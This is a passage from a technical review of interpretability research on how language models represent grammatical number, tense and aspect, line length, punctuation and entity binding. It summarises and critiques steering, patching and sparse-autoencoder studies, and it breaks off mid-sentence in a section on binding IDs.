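Marks and colleagues reported that gradient estimates were accurate for most features but too small in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Solinsky and Pakhomov had trouble in the same places. Averaging the gradient over ten points, as Marks and colleagues did, reduces the error. A low gradient in an early layer is therefore poor evidence that a feature doesn't matter. Gradients are still useful for choosing what to test, which is how Yao and colleagues used them.

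### Untrained models and features without effects

A sensible label for an SAE feature is weak evidence that the network learned that feature, because SAEs can also find features with sensible labels in untrained networks. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, the labels' fuzzing scores were about as good for the random copies as for the trained original. Only a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored near chance. In small models such as Pythia-70m, the trained version scored higher. On another measure, Solinsky and Pakhomov found that their SAEs explained about the same share of the variance in Pythia-70m before and after the model was trained.

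One likely reason is that a random network still preserves which word it received. A feature active only on "keys" is easy to label and can appear without any training of the network. Heap and colleagues checked how many different tokens activate each feature. In trained models the variety grew from layer to layer, while in random models most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

With random embeddings, the vectors of "keys" and "lamps" are unrelated, so a feature that responds to hundreds of plural nouns has to come from training. An untrained model also has no subject-verb agreement for a patch to reverse. The objection is therefore much stronger against studies that rely on label scores than against those that measure the effect on the verb. Heap and colleagues recommend running every SAE method on a randomised model as well.

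Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) raise the opposite worry in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, that a feature can track a property accurately and still have no effect. They trained small two-layer transformers on artificial languages with known rules, including a fragment of English and a language of arithmetic expressions. The SAEs had a feature for each part of speech in the English fragment. In the arithmetic language, one feature was active exactly when one more expression would complete the sequence.

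Menon and colleagues found no effect from changing either kind of feature. The model still produced the right number of expressions when they set the arithmetic feature to its largest value, to zero, or to the negative of its largest value. Setting the adjective feature to ten different values did not change the mix of parts of speech or the share of grammatical sentences.

Menon and colleagues expect the same to happen in large models, but caution that the languages they studied are far simpler than real text. A feature may also seem inert because other features carry the same information, as Jing and colleagues suspect for Llama. Some studies, such as those by Marks and colleagues and by Solinsky and Pakhomov, select features by their effect on the verb, which excludes inert ones.

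Menon and colleagues' own remedy adds a term to the SAE's training loss. The term mixes the features of two similar activations from the same sequence, and it is lower when the model's output becomes the corresponding mixture of the two original outputs. With this change, the adjective feature made nouns more likely to come next, as expected. But the method found usable features only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. In this language, the words that can follow these never depend on earlier words. The method found no usable features for nouns, where the model needs attention to tell a subject from an object. Agreement across a clause also depends on attention, so the method would probably miss it too.

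## Steering generation along a direction: tense and aspect

Grammatical number in English has two values, and a model's choice usually shows in one verb, so researchers can measure it from the probabilities of the next word. Tense is harder to study. English has past, present and future, and each combines with four aspects, which gives twelve forms:

| | Past | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
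| Simple | wrote | writes | will write |
| Progressive | was writing | is writing | will be writing |
| Perfect | had written | has written | will have written |
| Perfect progressive | had been writing | has been writing | will have been writing |

Most tense and aspect combinations in English take several words. After "she had", the model might continue with "written", "been writing" or "a cold", so one word often isn't enough to identify the form. The differences in length also make activation patching harder, because the words after "wrote" and "will have been writing" are at different positions. Steering avoids that problem because researchers can add the same vector to the model's activations whatever the sentence.

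### Directions for tense and aspect

In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) studied tense and aspect together in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They collected 1,543 English sentences, each with a single combination of tense and aspect. Some came from an annotated corpus, and GPT-4o wrote others for the rare combinations. They used a separate set of 281 sentences for testing.

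For each layer, they summed the residual-stream vectors of all the tokens in a sentence, divided by the square root of the number of tokens, and trained linear probes on the result. They scored the probes by F1, which is 1 when a classifier finds every member of a class and makes no false identifications. The best probes reached 1.0 for tense, 0.98 for aspect and 0.92 to 0.93 for combinations of the two. Tense and aspect probes already scored above 0.9 at the embeddings, before any attention head had combined words. The summed vector at that point depends only on which tokens the sentence contains, and tokens like "will", "had" and "ing" are enough to identify most forms, so the early scores are weak evidence about what the model has computed.

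To find directions for steering, Klerings and colleagues used a variant of linear discriminant analysis (LDA). Ordinary LDA looks for the direction along which classes lie far apart relative to the spread within each class. For two classes with averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the coordinates vary within a class, the direction is

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

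Suppose the averages for past and present differ by 2 in each of two coordinates, but the variance within each tense is 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. If the coordinates vary independently, $w$ is proportional to (0.5, 2). It points mostly along the second coordinate, where the difference between tenses is larger relative to the spread within each tense.

The variant comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, who wanted vectors for properties without a natural opposite. "Past" contrasts with both "present" and "future", so each value gets its own vector, computed from its own sentences:

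$$\tilde h_w = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h_w)^{\dagger}\, \mathbb{E}(h_w)}{\lVert \mathrm{Cov}(h_w)^{\dagger}\, \mathbb{E}(h_w) \rVert}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}(h_w)$ is the average activation for the class. The symbol † marks a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the ordinary inverse, which doesn't exist when there are fewer sentences than dimensions.

### Are tense and aspect independent?

To compare tense with aspect, Klerings and colleagues then subtracted the past vector from the future vector to get a tense direction, and the perfect vector from the progressive vector to get an aspect direction. In layer 7 of Llama, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.02, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Across all such pairs, in the layers where steering worked best, the average was 0.045 in Llama and 0.118 in Qwen. They conclude that the models largely encode tense and aspect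 in independent subspaces.

The cosines are weak support for this, because almost any two directions in a large space are nearly at right angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes this objection to the work by Park and colleagues. With the same method, vectors for joy and sadness came out nearly orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions, and so did vectors for categories of random, unrelated words. For random directions in $n$ dimensions, the cosine has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.016, and a cosine of 0.02 is what chance would produce. The averages for the two models are higher than that, which suggests a slight overlap if anything. (Real activations don't spread evenly over all dimensions, so the true chance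 level may be higher too.)

Behaviour is a better test of independence than the angle between the tense and aspect vectors. If steering the tense of a sentence leaves its aspect unchanged, the model can handle the two separately.

### Steering whole sentences

Klerings and colleagues added a multiple $\alpha$ of the target vector to the residual stream in one layer, at the last position, each time the model produced a token. They used three tasks:

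- In the first, the model writes a sentence of its own choice, in response to one of 83 prompts such as "Generate one sentence:".
- In the second, the prompt shows two sentences, each followed by a copy, and the model has to copy a third.
- In the third, the examples show a change of tense or aspect, such as "I have been walking" becoming "I have walked", and the model has to apply the same change to a new sentence.

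To score an output, the researchers ran it through the model again without steering and applied the probes. They discarded outputs that had no verb or were too repetitive, for example those in which at least 30 per cent of two-word sequences were repeats. Efficacy is the share of all outputs that pass these filters and have the target property.

| Task | Property | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Free sentence | Tense | 94% (Llama), 96% (Qwen) |
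| Free sentence | Aspect | 66% (Llama), 51% (Qwen) |
| Copying or changing a sentence | Best case | 73% (Qwen, tense) |
| Copying or changing a sentence | Worst case | 18% (both models, aspect) |

These are the best results from a search over all layers and many strengths, so an untuned intervention would do worse. The free-sentence task is also the easiest, because some sentences would have been in the target tense without steering. For the other two tasks, Klerings and colleagues left out sentences that already had the target property. The lower scores on copying are more informative, because the added vector has to override a tense that is visible in the prompt.

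Selectivity is the share of outputs that pass the efficacy test and also keep the other property, such as aspect when the target is a tense. It averaged below 50 per cent, partly because it can never exceed efficacy, which was often low. But Klerings and colleagues also report that steering one property often changed the other, which is evidence against the two being fully independent.

The researchers also tried subtracting the vector of the original tense or aspect while adding the new one. This lowered efficacy by an average of 4 per cent in Llama and 12.5 per cent in Qwen, and also lowered selectivity. Removing only the part of the activation that lay along the original vector mostly avoided these losses, but worked little better than adding the new vector alone.

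### Strength, fluency and change of topic

The right steering strength $\alpha$ depends on the size of the activations. It was between 5 and 25 for Llama and between 100 and 250 for Qwen, whose activations are generally larger. Activations also grow from layer to layer, and the best $\alpha$ tended to grow with them. In Llama, steering worked best in layers 11 to 13 for tense and 14 to 19 for aspect. *SLAM* (2026) found a similar range for SAE features related to tense, aspect and mood, which tended to peak in layers 13 and 14 of a 2-billion-parameter model and between layers 9 and 22 of a 9-billion-parameter model, while features for prefixes and suffixes peaked by layer 8.

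Klerings and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Steering raised perplexity only slightly in 8 of 14 settings for Llama and 11 of 14 for Qwen. Copying produced several outliers, and Qwen's text collapsed when they steered aspect in free sentences.

Steering with a tense vector can change the subject of a text while leaving it fluent. When prompted for a random sentence, Llama wrote "The sun is shining brightly in the sky" without steering. With the past vector, it wrote about the sun shining on the day of a wedding. The present vector produced a 25-year-old student's self-introduction, even though the original sentence was already in the present tense. The future vector produced text about going to the store for milk. The vectors may encode some of the topics common in each tense, along with the tense itself.

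Klerings and colleagues measured such shifts by comparing steered and unsteered outputs with BERTScore, which matches words by the similarity of their vectors in context. The average score was 0.56 when the model wrote sentences freely, 0.69 when it copied and 0.77 when it changed a sentence. The last two tasks give the model content to keep, which probably explains their higher scores. Changing the verb form also lowers the score a little, so a score below 1 doesn't necessarily mean the topic changed.

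Work on other steering targets suggests that these side effects get worse as researchers steer more positions. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the highest usable strength for a Gemma model was 50 when the vector was added only to the last prompt token, 5 when it was added to every prompt token, and 3 when it was added to every token of both prompt and answer. Attention heads at all later positions can also attend to the altered activations, so their effects can accumulate. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) found that in 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, under one common method, the share of replies that were fluent and expressed the intended concept fell from 36 to 10 per cent as the model got stuck repeating itself.

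Steering less often can avoid repetitive text. *VERS* (2026) added a vector only at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer, to remove expressions of doubt. The effect lasted up to the 50th paragraph, and repetition fell as the answer went on. Checking only whether steering achieves its target can miss repetition. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) pushed models from English into Chinese, and strong steering in later layers made the text more repetitive even where the model kept to Chinese.

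### A worked example: "It is snowing"

One of the copying prompts for Llama contained "He is crying" and "We were having dinner", each written twice, and then "It is snowing" once. Without steering, the model completes the pattern with "It is snowing." Klerings and colleagues then added the past vector, which should change the output to "It was snowing." Only "is" should change, because "snowing" marks the progressive aspect and names the event. Their best setting for steering tense in Llama on copying prompts was layer 11 with $\alpha = 15$.

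They varied the position of the vector, and repeated the test with a prompt whose examples turn past sentences into present ones, so that the model should change "It was snowing" to "It is snowing":

| Where they added the past vector | Copying "It is snowing" | Changing "It was snowing" to the present |
|---|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Only the last verb token, the sentence end or the final token of the prompt | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
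| The generated token just before the verb | It was snowing. | It was snowing. |
| The generated verb tokens | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| The final tokens throughout generation | It was a day... | It was a year... |

The steering in the third row works because a model predicts each word at the position before it. The vector can still affect the choice between "is" and "was" at "It", but by the verb's position the model has already written "is". Steering throughout generation also produces "was", but the vector keeps affecting the text after the tense is set, and the output no longer mentions the snow. Klerings and colleagues made these comparisons on only three examples per task, so the best position may differ for other sentences.

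A correct output must put the verb in the past, keep the progressive aspect and describe the same event. "It was a day" meets only the first condition. In the second task, when Klerings and colleagues also subtracted the original tense vector, steering throughout generation gave "It was raining." This is fluent, past and progressive, so it would pass every test that goes into efficacy and selectivity, but it describes different weather from the original sentence. In another case, "He has thought about this" became "He had not thought about anything else", which has the right tense and aspect but adds a negation. A stricter check than BERTScore would reduce the original and the output to their subject, base verb, object and negation, and require all four to match.

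Changing a sentence's aspect changes part of its content, even when the edit is perfect. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) uses the pair "Lena ran downstairs" and "Lena was running downstairs". The first implies that Lena reached the bottom, and the second leaves this open. Researchers who steer aspect can therefore require the output to keep the same person and action, but not the same outcome.

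### Tense features across eight languages

*TenseLoC* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2025) looked for tense in the base Llama-3.1 8B model. Its dataset contains simple sentences in English, German, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Thai, each in the past, present and future. One version of the dataset leaves out words like "yesterday". Thai verbs have no tense endings, so Thai sentences mark time with separate words.

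Linear probes at the main verb could detect tense from early layers onwards. The main verb is the same word in "We will lack" and "We lack", so attention must already have carried information from "will" to the verb. Probes trained on one language also worked on others, best within a language family and in layers 20 to 30, but transfer to Hindi and Thai was mostly poor. Brinkmann and colleagues had found SAE features for tense that several languages share, which fits the partial transfer.

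To find where the model uses tense, Tumurchuluun and colleagues applied causal tracing. They gave the model a sentence such as "Lily the cat relaxed on the mat and she ate an apple", followed by the same sentence cut off before "ate". They added random noise to the embeddings of the words that carry tense, then restored the original activations in a few layers at a time and measured

$$\Delta p = p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupt}}$$

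where $p$ is the probability of the correct verb. Recovery was greatest for the attention outputs around layer 16, in all the languages. They call this part of the model necessary for tense, but restoring activations tests sufficiency rather than necessity. The prompt also contains the answer, "ate", so the restored activations may carry the word itself as well as its tense.

For steering, they trained SAEs on Wikipedia text in seven languages. They picked features in layers 15 and 16 that matched words like "did" and "will" and also helped a probe identify tense. They kept the features that improved accuracy on 30 practice questions per tense, then multiplied those features' activations by a constant on 500 new questions. One question reads "Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman", with "barks", "barked" and "will bark" as options, so guessing would score 33 per cent. The table gives the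 percentage of correct answers in English.

| Features | Change | Past | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | SAE inserted, features unchanged | 81 | 39 | 77 |
| Past | ×5, layer 15 | 84 | 36 | 85 |
| Present | ×5, both layers | 72 | 50 | 81 |
| Future | ×5, layer 15 | 83 | 38 | 87 |
| Past | Set to zero, both layers | 78 | 40 | 73 |
| Present | Set to zero, both layers | 81 | 37 | 76 |
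| Future | Set to zero, both layers | 81 | 39 | 75 |

Strengthening the features raised accuracy on their own tense by 3 to 11 points. This is evidence that they influence the model, but the effect is much weaker than the one Yao and colleagues got by swapping activations, which reversed most of the model's preference for a verb. Setting the features to zero lowered accuracy by only 2 or 3 points, so there is little evidence that the model needs them. Tumurchuluun and colleagues suggest that other features compensate.

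The features are also not very specific. The "past" features raised accuracy by 8 points on future questions, more than on past ones, and removing them also lowered accuracy more on future questions. This is because all 6 features chosen for the past and all 11 chosen for the present are also among the 24 chosen for the future. Some of them may help the model match a verb to a time expression, whatever the tense.

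Strengthening the English features raised accuracy on German questions from 63 to 68 per cent for the past tense and from 61 to 72 per cent for the present, but hardly changed it for the future. Unlike English, German often puts the main verb of a future-tense sentence at the end, and Tumurchuluun and colleagues suspect that this is why. They have not ruled out other causes, such as how the tokenizer splits German words.

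### From control to normal use

Both steering studies show that later components respond to the directions they found. But a direction that controls the verb under steering is not necessarily one the model normally uses for it, as Solinsky and Pakhomov's feature 4:mlp:961 showed for number. Klerings and colleagues' subtraction results leave the same doubt about tense. If the model kept a sentence in the present mainly through the present direction, removing that direction should have made it easier to switch to the past, but it barely helped.

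Replacing a direction's value with one the model produces on another prompt gives stronger evidence. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo2-7B openings such as "In 1960 there". The model prefers "was" or "were" after past years and "is", "are" or "will" after later ones. Using distributed alignment search, they found a single direction at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22, whose value determines the tense. When they replaced that value with the one from a prompt with a different year, the verb changed to match. The search found no such direction in an untrained copy of the model, and randomly chosen directions did not have this effect.

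The swapped values all come from ordinary prompts. But the result covers only the step from a year to a tense. In early layers, values taken from four-digit numbers that weren't years also worked. Nobody has reported the same test for Klerings and colleagues' directions. That test would swap the directions' natural values between past-tense and present-tense sentences just before the verb.

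## Case studies of layout: line breaks, position and punctuation

Grammatical number and tense each take only a few values, but layout also involves quantities. In text with a fixed line width, such as old emails, a model must estimate how many characters a line already contains to predict where it will break. But the model receives tokens as numerical IDs that don't show their length, and the input doesn't state the line width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks.

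One prompt has a line width of 50 characters. It contains two complete lines and then an unfinished one, "element with atomic number 13, also called". The unfinished line has 42 characters, which leaves room for 8 more. The next word, "aluminum", needs 9 with the space before it, so the line should break first. If the atomic number is 50 instead of 13, the next word is "tin", which needs only 4 with the space and fits.

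The model can only infer the line width. The first line has 49 characters, and the next word would have brought it to 53, so the limit could be anything from 49 to 52. In the aluminum prompt, Claude assigns a probability of 0.79 to a line break.

### Counting along a curve

Each token's embedding contains information about the token's length, and attention heads in the first two layers combine these lengths into a count of the characters in the line so far. One head in layer 0 attends to the previous line break for roughly the first four tokens of a line. Tokens average about four characters, so the head's output then represents a count of about 16. Its attention later spreads over the most recent tokens, and its output shifts to higher counts, adjusted for whether those tokens are longer or shorter than average. Other heads make this switch earlier or later in the line. Five heads in layer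 0 account for 93 per cent of the variance in the count, and eleven heads across both layers account for 97 per cent.

Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to see how the model stores the character count. They found ten features that track the count, each active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count rises.

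They then took prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 residual stream for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisted curve, like a bent spring, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variance. A vector's position along the curve corresponds to the count.

Storing 150 counts along a curve lets their vectors have similar lengths and still point in different directions. On a straight line, the vector for 150 would have to be much longer than the vector for 1, and the model's rescaling steps remove most differences in length. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would use up 150 dimensions.

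A linear probe would not have revealed this shape. It predicted the count after layer 1 almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but that doesn't show that the model represents the count along a single direction. A probe can predict the count if it rises steadily along some direction, even if the representation also curves through others, just as height alone identifies each step of a spiral staircase.

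### Comparing the count with the width

At each line break, the residual stream contains a similar curved representation of the width of the line that just ended. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare this width with the count. The query comes from the current token and carries the count, and the key comes from the line break and carries the width.

A two-dimensional version shows how this can work. Suppose the model places a count or width $n$ on a circle, at

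$$u(n) = (\cos \omega n,\ \sin \omega n)$$

and the head's weights rotate the count by an angle $\omega\varepsilon$. For count $i$ and width $k$, the dot product is then

$$u(i + \varepsilon) \cdot u(k) = \cos\big(\omega\,(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

This is largest when $k - i = \varepsilon$, meaning exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the head attends to the line break most strongly at character 42 of a 50-character line and at character 92 of a 100-character line. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, the head could essentially only multiply them. The product would be 42 × 50 = 2,100 with 8 characters left, but 60 × 100 = 6,000 with 40 left, so a high score would not mean the line was nearly full.

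In the residual stream, the directions for character counts and line widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found that after a boundary head applies its query and key weights, the similarity is close to 1 where the line width is slightly larger than the character count.

A single circle, however, would not separate neighbouring character counts well enough. If it covered 150 counts, one more character would turn the vector by only 2.4 degrees and change the dot product by less than 0.1 per cent. The extra twists in Claude's curve separate neighbouring counts better, but they also make the vectors for some distant counts similar. This is a form of the interference that comes with packing many features into few dimensions.

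Claude also uses several boundary heads with different offsets. One gives nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. Another's output varies most between 5 and 15, and a third's between 10 and 20, so the sum of their outputs distinguishes all these cases.

### Deciding whether the word fits

Later in the model, the residual stream contains both the number of characters left on the line and the length of the likely next word. These lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a later component can read both and in effect subtract the length from the space left. With 8 characters left, "aluminum" gives 8 − 9 = −1 (counting the space before the word), so the line should break. "Tin" gives 8 − 4 = 4, so the line can continue.

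Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a flat boundary could separate positions in real text where the line breaks from positions where it doesn't. Given one of each, the boundary ranked the line-break position higher 91 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some features are active only when the next word is too long to fit on the line, and they make a line break more likely. Others are active when the word just fits, and they make a break less likely.

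### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues ran two kinds of intervention on the count. When they removed the curve's subspace from one early layer, the model's predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break, but hardly changed elsewhere. They also replaced the count in the aluminum prompt with another count $c$:

$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation at count $c$. They did this at the last two tokens, in three neighbouring early layers. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. Similar interventions on the number of characters left also changed the prediction.

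In listings of changes to source code, where "@@" marks the start of a section, some of the counting heads attend to "@@" instead of the previous line break. Gurnee and colleagues used this for another test, inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length. The heads attended to it, and the model became much less likely to break the line. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tested had only a moderate effect. The few with larger effects were mostly code symbols, and strings that drew more attention from the heads tended to disrupt the prediction more. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the mechanism predicted a mistake that nobody had used to discover it.

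### One behaviour in one model

The study shows that a production model can store a quantity along a curve and compute with it by rotation, but not how common this is. It also leaves parts of Claude's line breaking unexplained, including how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width and how it handles words that span several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues chose a task that Claude does well, and they suspect this is partly why the mechanism was so clear.

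T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same representation in open models. Gemma-2 models predicted 71 to 78 per cent of line breaks correctly, compared with 12 to 20 per cent for GPT-2 models. Pythia-410m scored 64 per cent, far above the larger GPT-2 XL, so training data probably matters more than size for this task. Most of the models had a smooth curve, but their counts were easiest to read between layers 3 and 18, later than in Claude.

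T-Tech ran no interventions. It also wrapped every text at 150 characters, so a token 42 characters into a line always had about 108 left. The curve could therefore represent either the characters already used or the characters remaining. Gurnee and colleagues varied the line width, which let them separate the two counts.

### Why a list of features is a poor description

Claude represents a count such as 42 characters by how strongly two or three neighbouring features are active, rather than with a single feature. Ten features reproduce the curve quite closely, but describing a boundary head with them requires a separate weight for each pair of count and width features, whereas a single rotation covers every pair. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax".

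The features are also hard to recognise individually. When Gurnee and colleagues read the passages that activated them, dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks. The differences between them became clear only on text with controlled widths. T-Tech likewise found that automatic labels for such features in open models often sounded plausible but omitted their role in tracking position.

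The curve isn't a complete substitute for features, though. To plot it, a researcher has to know which quantity to measure. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching alone and made little progress, partly because they did not yet know to separate the count from the width. The features led them to the right quantities. With the same approach they found features for the row and column of a cell in Markdown tables, with similar curves, but they reported no interventions on these. (Markdown is a way of marking up plain text, for example with asterisks for bold.)

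### Features that are active much of the time

Position in a sentence or paragraph matters at every token, so a feature for it should be active often. SAEs learn many "dense" features, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and some researchers have treated these as flaws in training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested that view on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025). They removed the subspace of the dense features from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features than one trained when they instead removed the same number of ordinary features. Dense features therefore reflect something in the model's activations. They often come in pairs that point in opposite directions.

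To find position features, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues correlated each dense feature's direction with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. They counted a correlation above 0.4 or below -0.4 as a match. Features for position in a sentence or paragraph occur mainly before layer 10, and features for position in the whole text occur throughout the model. In one example, extra line breaks inside a paragraph did not reset a paragraph feature, so the feature seems to follow paragraph divisions and not just the line-break character.

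They found that individual part-of-speech categories such as "verb" predicted poorly when a dense feature would be active. A combined class of nouns, names, verbs, adjectives and adverbs did better, scoring about 0.8 for many features in early layers, compared with 0.5 for guessing. These features thus separate content words from words like "the" and "of", but don't amount to a full set of grammatical categories.

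The evidence for what these position and part-of-speech features represent is only correlational. The retraining test doesn't cover the sentence and paragraph features, because it used layer 25 and those features occur in much earlier layers. More than half of the dense features remain unexplained.

### Quotation marks and brackets

Causal evidence on punctuation is strongest in small models built to be easy to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero, so each neuron had few connections. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do a given task.

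One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP, one neuron is active on both single and double quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit has only 12 nodes and 9 connections.

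Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A head averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made it use too many.

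Across their tasks, the circuits still worked when Gao and colleagues replaced everything else in the model with its average value, the stricter kind of sufficiency test that Marks and colleagues also used. Performance collapsed when they removed the circuits. It is less clear how closely the circuits resemble those in ordinary transformers, which were about 16 times larger for the same tasks. One similarity is that ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and mapped that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

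### Markdown in reward models

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, tested markup features in larger models, specifically reward models, which score answers to guide the training of chat assistants. Reward models often prefer a well-formatted wrong answer to a plain correct one. The researchers generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one in Markdown and one in plain text, and selected ten SAE features that were consistently more active on the Markdown versions. They set these features to zero while the model scored other pairs of answers. The table gives the percentage of these pairs in which one reward model, Skywork, preferred the correct answer.

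| Change to the model | Correct answer has more formatting | Same formatting | Wrong answer has more formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 |
| Ten features set to zero | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 |
| Average difference subtracted | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 |

Removing the features reduced the bias toward answers with more formatting and did little harm when the answers had equal formatting. Across six Llama-based models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points when the wrong answer had more formatting. Some of the change may come from the SAE's reconstruction error, which the method doesn't add back.

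The last row shows a cruder method that subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain-text activations. Sun, Yu and colleagues conclude from its failure that an SAE is necessary, but the comparison doesn't establish that, because subtracting the same vector from both answers leaves the difference between them unchanged at that layer. In Skywork, the subtraction turned a preference for formatting into a preference for plain text. Deleting the direction from each activation, as in amnesic probing, would be a fairer alternative.

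Most of the strongest formatting features were in layers 1 to 3, but the search covered only layers 0 to 9 because the base model's SAEs reconstructed later layers poorly. One feature in layer 3 responds to the asterisks that mark bold text, but its automatic label describes passages about key features of products or ideas. Labels can also make features look more distinct than they are. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists seven features under punctuation, nearly all described as marking the boundaries of sentences or clauses.

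### Information stored at punctuation marks

A model's activations at a punctuation mark can also hold information about the words before it. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained three models to answer questions such as "Is Harry round?" from a few facts and rules. One layer at a time, they set to zero either the activations at full stops and question marks or all the other activations. In GPT-2, the activations at these punctuation marks were both necessary and sufficient for good accuracy in 5 of 12 layers, compared with 1 of 24 in a DeepSeek model and none in Gemma.

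The GPT-2 result is less surprising than it sounds, because the question mark ends the prompt and a model that attends only leftward can gather information from the whole text there. Full stops give better evidence that models store information at punctuation partway through a prompt. When Chauhan and colleagues replaced the activation at the first full stop with the corresponding one from another prompt, GPT-2 and DeepSeek often answered according to the other prompt's first sentence, most often when the replacement was in layer 4. The replacement hardly affected Gemma's answers.

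## Counterfactual prompts: how a model ties attributes to entities

Researchers use counterfactual prompts to study binding, such as how a model keeps track of which of two objects is brass and which is oak. Like the second sentence of a minimal pair, a counterfactual prompt supplies activations to swap into another run. But researchers word it so that competing hypotheses about the mechanism predict different answers after the swap.

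### The repeated name in GPT-2 Small

An early and influential circuit study used a simpler task, in which the model only has to choose between two names. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 Small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". Across many such prompts, the right name's logit was higher than the wrong name's 99.3 per cent of the time, and by 3.56 on average, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as likely. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task but reports an accuracy of only 79.7 per cent for the same model, perhaps because it requires the right name to be more likely than every other word, not just the other name.

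Wang and colleagues removed a head's information by replacing its output with an average over prompts that had the same grammar but three different names, so that no name was repeated. Using path patching, they worked backwards from the output and found three main groups of attention heads:

- Duplicate-token heads detect the repetition. At the second "John" they attend to the first one and write its position into the stream.
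- S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) suppress the repeated name. They attend from the last word to the second "John" and change the queries of the next group, so that those heads attend less to "John".
- Name-mover heads attend from the last word to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The signal that suppresses "John" is mostly a pointer to the name's position, with less information about the name itself. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the outputs of the heads that detect repetition with outputs from other prompts. When those prompts had altered position information, the replacement had at least 88 per cent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they had a different repeated name in the same place, it had less than 8 per cent of that effect. Pointers also appear in larger models.

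The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. When the output of every other head is replaced with its average, the circuit keeps 87 per cent of the logit difference. The circuit is probably incomplete. When the researchers removed all the name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over the copying. They also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently. They did not analyse the MLPs, although the model fails at the task without them.

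Wang and colleagues used their knowledge of the circuit to predict an error. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something away, so that both names appeared twice. GPT-2 Small then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence was about John. So the model largely solves the task by ruling out the repeated name, which doesn't require it to represent who did what to whom.

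### Binding IDs

Ruling out a repeated name doesn't help when a prompt places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asks for Bob's city. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied such questions, mainly in LLaMA-30b. They proposed that the model marks Alice and France as belonging together by adding a binding ID to each. For entity $e$ and attribute $a$ in pair number $k$, the activations are

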